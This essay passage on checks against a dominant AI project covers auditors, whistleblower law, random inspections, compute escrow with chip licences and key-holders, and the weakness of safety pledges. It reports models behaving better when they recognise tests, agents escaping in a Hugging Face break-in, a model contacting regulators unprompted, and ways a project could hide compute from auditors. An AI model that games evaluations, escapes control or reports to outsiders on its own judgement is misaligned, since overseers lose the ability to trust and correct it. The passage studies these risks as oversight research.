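A government that appointed auditors itself would draw on the same small group of specialists that developers use. METR, for example, is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can also hire these specialists or buy their companies. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help, but strict rules would exclude some of the few people who understand the systems. Nuclear operators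 deal with scarce expertise partly by reviewing one another, but a dominant AI project would have no peers to review it.

Six people also can't read everything that a large AI company's models do. They need AI to search the records, and a dominant project would own the best AI for that. If evaluators use it, they may be relying on the system under suspicion to inspect itself. If they use a weaker system, they may miss what a stronger one has hidden. One compromise is to search with both and have people examine the cases where the results differ.

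### What if the model knows it is a test?

Models can also mislead evaluators by behaving better when they recognise a test. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the company's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a long series of clean results can be much weaker evidence than it appears. If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time in similar situations. But suppose the model recognised 270 of those tests and behaved well in them for that reason. Only the other 30 are informative, and the evaluator may not know which they were. With the same confidence, 30 clean results show only that the model misbehaves less than about 10% of the time.

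More realistic tests help until the model learns to recognise those too. Embedded evaluators can do better by looking at what the model did when nobody was testing it. Apollo will examine internal use at OpenAI for attempts at subversion, and METR will search records from a training run. Embedded evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, though this may omit some of what influences its behaviour. Goodfire's study of models' internal workings might eventually reveal some of what is missing.

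Employees could tell evaluators which records to look at first. Von Arx told MPR News that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But Apollo's terms make a confidential warning difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who wants to report a manager to the auditors still can't do so without the company finding out first.

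## Will staff report danger, and does the law protect them?

If a dominant project keeps its strongest models to itself, its employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders that something is wrong. OpenAI employees saw agents misbehaving almost two months before the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

A contract may forbid employees from warning about danger, and the company may fire those who do or cancel their shares. Whoever receives a warning may not believe it, or may have no power to act.

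### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from disclosing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

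Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. Kokotajlo has said the sum was about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI backed down within days of the report. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity, and released most of them from the promise. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Bad publicity ended the threat, and it would put less pressure on a project with no rivals for its staff and customers.

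In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories called on AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

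Retaliation can be hard to prove even where it is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most colleagues deciding whether to speak up themselves.

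### What the law covers

Legal protection depends on who is speaking, what they report and whom they tell. California and the European Union have laws that cover AI staff, but as of mid-November 2026 Congress had not yet passed the main American federal proposal.

| Law | Who | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general rule | Any employee | A breach of the law, including the state's AI safety law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
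| California, extra rule for AI | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| European Union | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
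| Proposed US act | Current and former employees; a 2026 version adds contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer or the federal government, including Congress |

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* noted in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have done so. A project that took the lead through more efficient training might stay below the threshold.

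SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The danger must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. The institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and neither would an enormous cyberattack directed by a person. That gap is serious if the worry is that a project's own leaders will misuse its models. An employee who reported those leaders would have to rely on the general rule and reasonably believe that the leaders had broken a law.

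Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government in May 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, that the agents might break out. To be protected, the employee would have needed reason to expect harm above California's threshold, or to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law, perhaps by ignoring its own published safety framework.

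*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law leaves out contractors, whom developers often use to test models for danger, and it doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

SB 53 deals with some of the problems described in the 2024 letter. Developers can't use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities. In a retaliation case, the law can shift the burden of proof to the employer, and a court can order the employer to stop retaliating. An employee's own lawsuit is a bigger deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, because the fine is at most $10,000, which a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in every six or seven seconds.

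The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee who made a report every month and share reports with its directors at least quarterly, excluding any director a report accuses. Such a channel could have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, when it depended on two or three senior insiders. But the law doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier if few people can use the channel. The institute also found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, so a protected warning might not lead to any action.

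In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of a report, which matters in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies. Staff can go straight to the authorities, and the Commission's AI Office runs an encrypted channel that accepts anonymous reports. Staff can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

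However, the European rules have a large gap. They protect reports of a breach, but the AI Act has an exemption for research, so someone worried about a model that the project uses only for its own research may have no breach to report. A researcher in San Francisco would depend mainly on American law anyway.

The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help most with dangers that aren't illegal. It would let staff report a danger without showing that it could kill 50 people. It would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle retaliation disputes in private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the act in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no progress beyond its referral to a Senate committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still arguing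 over that bill on 12 November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026), and it is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment.

### Do rewards work better than protection?

At best, protection leaves employees no worse off for speaking up. Some American laws go further and pay them for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator.

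Employees had an advantage in exposing fraud because they learned about it while doing their jobs. But of those whose names became public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because they had spoken up. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protections Congress introduced in 2002 had made employees more likely to come forward, although their data ended only two years later.

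Financial rewards seem to have made more difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are more common in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. If rewards encouraged people to invent accusations, healthcare might be expected to have a larger share of frivolous lawsuits, but it didn't. However, the study could count only frauds that came to light, and healthcare may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

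The SEC has run its own reward programme since Congress authorised it in 2010. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) recorded more than $255 million in awards to 47 people. A year later, 48 people received just over $60 million, according to the *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

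Payments on that scale show that the programme produces usable cases, but not how much fraud it prevents. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* describes research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who found that after the programme became law, a measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22% at companies not already subject to state whistleblower laws. This suggests that managers behave better when their staff could profit from reporting them, though a risk score is only an indirect measure of fraud.

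These programmes would be difficult to copy for AI because they pay whistleblowers a share of a penalty. If a company builds a dangerous model without breaking a law, there is no penalty to share. Even a clear breach may bring too small a reward. California's fines for other violations of SB 53 are capped at $1 million each, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo risked. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower who had substantially helped the SEC received nothing because the agency hadn't collected any money.

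Rewards can also attract a very large number of reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent around 12,000 of them. Some people may delay reporting until the wrongdoing, and therefore their reward, has grown. The SEC reduced eight awards that year because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. For a danger that could become irreversible, it would make more sense to pay a fixed amount for an early, well-supported warning, whether or not a fine followed.

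### Making it harder to punish the right person

An overseer can also make retaliation less useful. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an overseer who relies on a witness to catch a misbehaving manager. The manager can threaten to punish the witness if the overseer steps in.

If the overseer acts only on reports, the manager can infer from any intervention that the witness talked. A witness frightened by the manager's threat of retaliation stays silent, so the overseer doesn't intervene and the manager never has to carry out the threat. An overseer who responds too readily to reports may therefore stop getting any. The remedy is to intervene sometimes when nobody has reported anything.

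Suppose a regulator oversees 100 teams at an AI project, with one potential witness in each, and ten witnesses report danger. If the regulator inspects only those ten teams, managers know whom to punish. If it also inspects a random 20% of the other 90, it inspects 28 teams in total, and only ten of the 28 witnesses in them, or 36%, reported anything.

Random inspections also make the threat expensive to maintain. Suppose managers have frightened all 100 witnesses into silence. The regulator still inspects 20 teams, and to keep the threat believable, managers have to punish 20 people who stayed silent. If losing each of them costs the project $5 million, keeping the witnesses silent now costs it $100 million.

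| Share of unreported teams inspected | Chance that the witness in an inspected team reported | Cost of keeping everyone silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0 |
| 20% | 36% | $100 million |
| 50% | 18% | $250 million |

The numbers are illustrative, but researchers have tested a related idea. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so nobody could be sure that a recorded complaint was real. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment by 271%, from 1.8%. Leaving out the names of workers' teams and supervisors had no significant effect on its own.

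The survey can still measure the real complaint rate despite the false complaints. If 20% of answers are automatic complaints and 28% of all records show a complaint, the real rate among the remaining answers is (28 − 20) ÷ 80, or 10%. An AI company's board could use such a survey to learn how many employees had felt pressure to hide test results. The survey wouldn't identify the dangerous model, so someone would still have to investigate.

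At the clothing company, only 14% of teams with a victim of physical harassment had more than one. A rule requiring two complainants before an investigation would miss most such cases. The same rule could miss a danger at an AI project if only one engineer had seen the evidence.

Random inspections protect witnesses less well when few people know the secret. If three engineers know about a hidden training run and an inspector goes straight to it, managers have three suspects. To hide the source, the inspector would have to search other runs too and avoid questions that reveal the tip. A project could also use its own AI to search employees' messages and file records to identify the source.

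### Shares and state secrets

Employees can lose money by reporting danger even if nobody retaliates. If an engineer holds $10 million of shares and their warning delays a major model, cutting the share price by 20%, they lose $2 million. They couldn't recover that money under any retaliation law. A whistleblower award of 10% of the fine would cover the loss only if the fine reached $20 million. Staff with shares have some reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company's value, but less if they expect to sell first. When most of OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023, many of them had a share sale at stake.

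Staff on a government-run project may be unable to describe a danger without revealing classified information. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. American intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who is supposed to send credible concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through the head of the agency. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Congress received it weeks later, after the dispute had become public.

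Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project have a dissent channel that would have to resolve concerns as well as record them. A representative could argue an employee's case so that the employee could stay anonymous. She also suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. For emergencies, she points to a system that American agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

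Fast reporting doesn't help if the leadership is the problem. A warning about the president's own use of a secret AI project would need to reach someone with security clearance whom the president couldn't fire, such as a member of Congress. That person would also need technical advice, because few legislators could judge a disputed test of an unreleased model.

### When AI replaces the witnesses

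All these protections work only if people are present to see what happens. Secretly training a model to serve one executive might once have required dozens of engineers. If 50 people had to help and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If AI did most of the work, that chance would fall to about 23% with five people involved and 5% with one.

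The calculation treats each decision as independent, which overstates the protection if one threat can silence everyone. It still shows why many employees can be a strong check even if each one is timid. A project could keep some of this protection by requiring several people from different departments to approve sensitive training runs. But the approvers would have to understand what they were approving, and each extra approval would slow the project down.

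### Should AI report wrongdoing itself?

If AI does the work that people used to do, it might also take over their role in reporting danger. An AI system has no income or career to protect, and it may have access to far more of a project's activity than any employee. If it could report suspicious requests, an executive who wanted its help with a secret plan would risk exposure with each one. Without AI reporting, automation could leave a project with no witnesses.

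AI models have already shown some inclination to report wrongdoing themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert regulators or journalists to apparent fraud when it was given access to email and told to act boldly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, told them to basically rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders for now. Anthropic accepted that such reporting could be justified in principle, but thought that Claude's judgement wasn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society had no arrangements for handling reports from AI models.

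The risk of mistakes is greatest when a model handles a huge number of tasks. Suppose it completes ten million a day, and ten of them involve serious wrongdoing. It reports nine of those ten, but also one in every thousand innocent tasks. Investigators would receive nine real reports and about 10,000 false ones each day. People could also feed a model forged evidence to get a rival investigated. A model that acts against its operators whenever it judges that they are doing wrong is also harder to control, especially if its values are flawed.

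To avoid some of these problems, the project and its overseer could agree on a short list of things a model must report, such as an instruction to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, and on who receives the reports. The model would follow an authorised procedure instead of deciding for itself when to go outside the company. If the list were specific enough to cut false reports to one task in a million, the nine real reports would come with about ten false ones, few enough for people to investigate.

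The main weakness of relying on AI models to report misconduct is that the project trains them. Retaliation laws protect only people, so managers could retrain a model that reported them or switch to one that wouldn't. A model secretly loyal to someone would not report that person. Reports would have to go to someone outside management, who would also need to stage occasional unannounced violations to check that the model still reported them.

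## Can computing power be held in escrow?

Most checks on an AI project work only if its managers and staff obey them. Forethought had seen no plan strong enough to make a centralised project respect its checks once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. Compute escrow is an attempt to enforce checks physically, by making the project's chips work only while another party agrees.

In ordinary escrow, a third party holds something valuable and hands it over only once agreed conditions are met. For example, a lawyer may hold a house buyer's deposit until the sale goes through.

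### How escrow protects internet domains

Every internet ending, such as .com or .org, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the master list of names and who registered them. If a registry collapsed and its list was lost, websites and email addresses could stop working. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, therefore makes registries deposit copies of their data with an independent escrow agent.

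ICANN's (2026) agreement with Verisign for the .web domain requires the company to send an escrow agent a full copy of its registry data every Sunday and at least the day's changes on other days. The agent has 24 hours to check each deposit and report to ICANN. Verisign pays the agent, but ICANN must approve the agent and its contract, and can send an auditor to check the agent's work.

The agent must give ICANN the data within 24 hours of written notice that a listed event has occurred, such as the end of the registry's contract, bankruptcy, repeated missed deposits, the failure of a critical function or a court order.

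Keeping websites running requires someone to take over a failing registry, as well as its data. According to ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator*, organisations in Canada, China and Britain stand ready to run a failing registry's five critical functions, and ICANN decides when there is an emergency. *Emergency Rescue*, by the British operator Nominet, lists thresholds that include four hours of downtime in a week for the system that looks up addresses and 24 hours for the one that registers names. New registries had to set aside between $18,000 and $300,000 to pay for a rescue, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*.

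ICANN has used the system several times. It kept nearly 1,900 .desi names running after their registry asked to give up its contract (ICANN, 2023). It took similar action over .nowruz because the registry's registration data service had been down for too long (ICANN, 2024). Nominet now runs seven domain endings this way.

These rescues are encouraging, but they involved small registries that were failing as businesses. Some older domain endings are exempt from the emergency programme. Even when the thresholds are precise, someone must still decide whether to act on them. Nominet recalls that several technical providers breached them in the early years, and that ICANN chose to fix the problems in place because a transfer would have been complicated.

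Registry escrow also has nearly the opposite purpose from compute escrow. It keeps a service going after its operator fails, whereas compute escrow would stop an operator that was working well. But an AI overseer could borrow the idea of a standby operator. If another organisation could keep an older, approved model running, a government that relied on the project's AI could suspend the project without losing the service, which would make its threat of suspension more believable. However, the standby operator would need its own copy of the weights, which adds to the risk of theft.

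### Four ways to do it with compute

Proposals for AI differ in what the third party holds.

| Design | Who holds what | What triggers release or refusal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | An overseer controls the project's compute budget | The project gets the next portion if it passes the tests for that stage | Proposed |
| Cloud suspension | A cloud company runs the chips that the project rents | A lawful order requires the company to cut the project off | Cloud companies can already cut customers off; a duty to do so for AI safety is a proposal |
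| Shared keys | Several people or bodies each hold part of a digital key to the chips | The chips stop or slow down unless enough holders sign a renewal | Proposed |
| Reserved compute | Safety researchers or overseers have a fixed share of the chips | A contract or pledge entitles them to use it | OpenAI made such a pledge in 2023 but reportedly didn't keep it |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something close to staged release. Each chip would have a finite budget of operations, and an authority would decide whether to renew that budget based on the current risk and the developer's compliance with safety rules.

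Suppose an overseer divides a training run into five equal stages. If the model fails a test after the second stage, the overseer can still withhold 60% of the compute. After the fourth stage only 20% is left, and the project will argue that stopping would waste everything it has spent. The most demanding tests should therefore come early. The overseer would also need some control over the compute for running the finished model, or its influence would end with the training run.

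Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a similar but voluntary proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI companies would adopt common limits and wait at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. But each company would keep control of its own chips, so the plan relies on the companies' willingness to stop.

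### Asking a cloud company to pull the plug

A cloud company is better placed than most outsiders to notice an undeclared training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that providers already have most of the non-confidential information they need to tell what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it uses. It proposes that providers keep records, verify customers' activities and act against those who break the rules.

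*Compute Monitoring*, a note in a Harvard law journal, warns that it might be an unconstitutional search for the US government to force providers to hand over users' data, especially if users had encrypted it. That objection is weaker against an order to suspend service, which could be based on the amount of compute and on evidence from auditors or staff, so the provider wouldn't have to read users' data.

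The provider's incentives are a bigger problem. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it. If either suspended service to Anthropic, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its stake. A legal duty to suspend service when ordered, with a heavy penalty for delay, would help, but the provider would still have a reason to contest the order.

### Chips that need permission

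A lock inside the chip would depend less on the cloud company. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such lock, called "offline licensing". Each licence is a digital key that lets the chip perform a set number of operations. The chip counts them, and when they run out, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence.

The chip can check a licence without an internet connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026) separates the slow decision to grant a licence from the fast counting inside the chip, so ordinary work never has to wait for the overseers. The licence has to specify something the chip can measure, such as operations or running time. A chip can't measure whether a model is dangerous, so people still have to judge that before they sign the licence.

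Offline licences are hard to withdraw early. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests giving them a time limit, so that an authority can revoke one by refusing to renew it. With a 90-day licence, a dangerous run could continue for up to 90 days after the overseers learned of it. A one-day licence would let them stop it within a day, but they would have to sign a new licence every day, and a missed signature would halt harmless work.

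Existing chips might support a basic version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update (a change to a chip's built-in software) could add licensing within a year. The chips would need secure memory and the ability to reject unauthorised or outdated firmware, both relatively common features.

Whoever controls the key that signs licences controls the project's compute. To avoid giving one person that power, cryptographers can split the key among, for instance, five holders, so that signing a licence requires any three of the five.

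### How many key-holders should have to agree?

Suppose there are five holders, and each has an independent 20% chance of being under someone's improper influence. If the project has captured them, they will sign a licence they should refuse. If a hostile group has captured them, they will refuse one they should sign. With a rule that three must agree, misuse succeeds if at least three are captured:

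10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or about 5.8%. Blocking a lawful request also takes three refusals, so it has the same probability. Changing the rule makes one mistake rarer and the other more common.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that misuse succeeds | Refusals needed to block | Chance that captured holders block lawful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 4 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 3 | 5.8% |
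| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2 | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 1 | 67% |

The number of signatures required could depend on the request. A large new training run, where misuse might be irreversible, could need four, and keeping an approved model in service could need two. This works only if the chips or inspectors can distinguish training from commercial use.

Extra key-holders, like separate checks, help less if they fail together. Suppose one government appoints three of the five holders, and those three always act together. If that group has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance of misuse under the three-signature rule rises from 5.8% with independent holders to 20%. Requiring four signatures lowers it to 7.2%, which is still about ten times the chance with independent holders.

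### What nuclear locks can and can't teach

Since the 1960s, the United States has used permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when officials feared that allied troops or a rogue officer might use the weapons without permission. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

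The military also worried about being unable to fire. For decades the US Navy kept these links off its submarine missiles, since an attack could cut a crew off from whoever held the codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged that the Air Force had set a similar code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied it. An AI project in a hurry would have the same motive to avoid delay, and so to ask for a licence that never expired.

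Refusing to unlock computing power would be much more expensive than refusing to unlock a warhead, because a locked data centre can't serve customers, whereas a locked warhead still deters attacks in peacetime. The nuclear codes also protect the president's control from disobedient officers, but they don't protect the public from the president. Restraining an AI project's leaders would require giving most of the keys to people those leaders can't appoint or dismiss.

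### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024, both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after the November 2023 board crisis, which left the team without Sutskever's influence, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew later summarised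 a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The promise's wording would have made it hard to enforce even if someone had the right to do so. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The pledge also covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total supply then grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

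This pledge was not backed by escrow, because the managers who made it also controlled the chips and decided what counted as keeping it. A stronger version would put the chips or a cloud account in the overseer's name, specify the quality of the chips, and define the share as a percentage of the project's current compute. Outside evaluators need such an arrangement too. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, for example. An evaluator that has to ask the project to fund each test can run only the tests the project agrees to fund.

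Another approach is to limit what the project does with the rest of its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share a company spends on making its models more capable. In the paper's example, the cap cuts that share from 66% to 20% and leaves 51% for serving customers. The company would log every job, publish its totals every two weeks and describe a random sample of the projects it had classed as outside capabilities work. An auditor would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators verify such figures, but disclosure doesn't give anyone outside the company control of its chips.

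### What if the project owns its data centres?

A cloud company can't cut off a project that has its own data centres. Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker AMD alone would give it hundreds of thousands of chips and roughly six gigawatts of computing, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate.

Locks inside the chips would still work if the project owned its chips, but someone would have to install them. The project could refuse a firmware update that adds the locks, and if it is already dominant, it has little reason to accept one. It could also tamper with chips in its own buildings. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* suggests that attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. But a dominant project could afford the equipment and would have the best AI for finding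 flaws in the locks.

A project has to keep buying chips to stay ahead, and few companies can make them. A law requiring those manufacturers to fit locks to their chips would cover the project's next purchase, even if it couldn't cover the chips already installed. The law would be harder to enforce if the project designed its own chips, as Google does, because an outsider would have to verify that the designers hadn't left themselves a way around the lock.

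Chip locks also do little to stop someone from using stolen weights, because the thief can run them on unlocked chips elsewhere, and running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did. The thief would still need a great deal of compute to run millions of copies or train a successor. Escrow is therefore better at preventing a dangerous model from being trained than at stopping its use once the weights have been copied.

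### What if the key-holders want something in return?

Holders who can refuse to sign can also demand something in return for signing. If four of five holders had to sign, any two could threaten a complete shutdown and ask for money, jobs or political favours. A shutdown would cost a project with revenue of $50 billion a year about $1 billion a week. A government could use its key to make the project censor its models or spy on opponents.

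Clear limits on the holders would reduce this danger. Holders could be required to give reasons, which a court could review quickly, and a substitute could step in for anyone who refused without good cause. The rules could also list in advance the events that justify action, as ICANN's escrow agreement does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that general rules built into the chips are harder to use against a particular developer than discretionary licences are. But when there is only one dominant project, every general rule is in practice a rule about that project. A strict list may also leave out the danger that actually appears.

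### What if training needs less compute?

Compute escrow becomes weaker as developers learn to train strong models with fewer operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

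Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute could miss powerful models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, which it expects to affect its own models more than most developers'.

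A lower threshold would help only for a limited time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year, based on the initial stage of training between 2012 and 2023. For developers catching up with existing capabilities, it finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

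| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁶ run would need after two years | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, since dangerous training might soon fit on clusters too small to monitor. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that matching one of them might still take about 10²⁶ even with the better methods of 2026.

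The objection is weaker for a single dominant project than for a worldwide agreement, because overseers only have to find the project's own clusters, not every small cluster on Earth. A licence that counts every operation has no threshold for the project to stay below, and a project that can train efficiently still gains from more chips.

But efficiency also makes a secret run easier to hide inside a large project. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. Suppose a project has 400,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. If it hid 6% of them, those 24,000 chips could do about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so an audit with a 6% error could still miss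 a run big enough to train a powerful model.

Overseers would therefore have to look at what models can do as well as how much compute went into them. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on a standard measure of the first stage of training, but further training raised their capability scores from 130 to 133 and then 140. Anthropic proposes testing what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring, and measuring how much AI contributes to building its successors. Key-holders could make the next licence depend on those results, but the results' reliability would depend on the auditors who checked them.

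## How far do charters and published safety policies bind?

An auditor or a holder of compute keys needs a standard to apply. They could use the project's own promises, but OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute shows the risk of relying on them.

Some kinds of promise are harder to abandon than others.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | The company, at any time | Nobody, unless it misled customers or investors | Bad publicity |
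| Published policy | Managers, often with the board's approval | The same | Bad publicity, staff protest |
| Contract | The parties, if they agree | The parties | Damages or a court order |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and shareholders, plus anyone with a veto | Mainly shareholders | A court order, or a ruling that an act was invalid |
| Agreement with a state | The company and the state together | The state | A court order |
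| Statute | The legislature | Usually a public authority | Fines and court orders |

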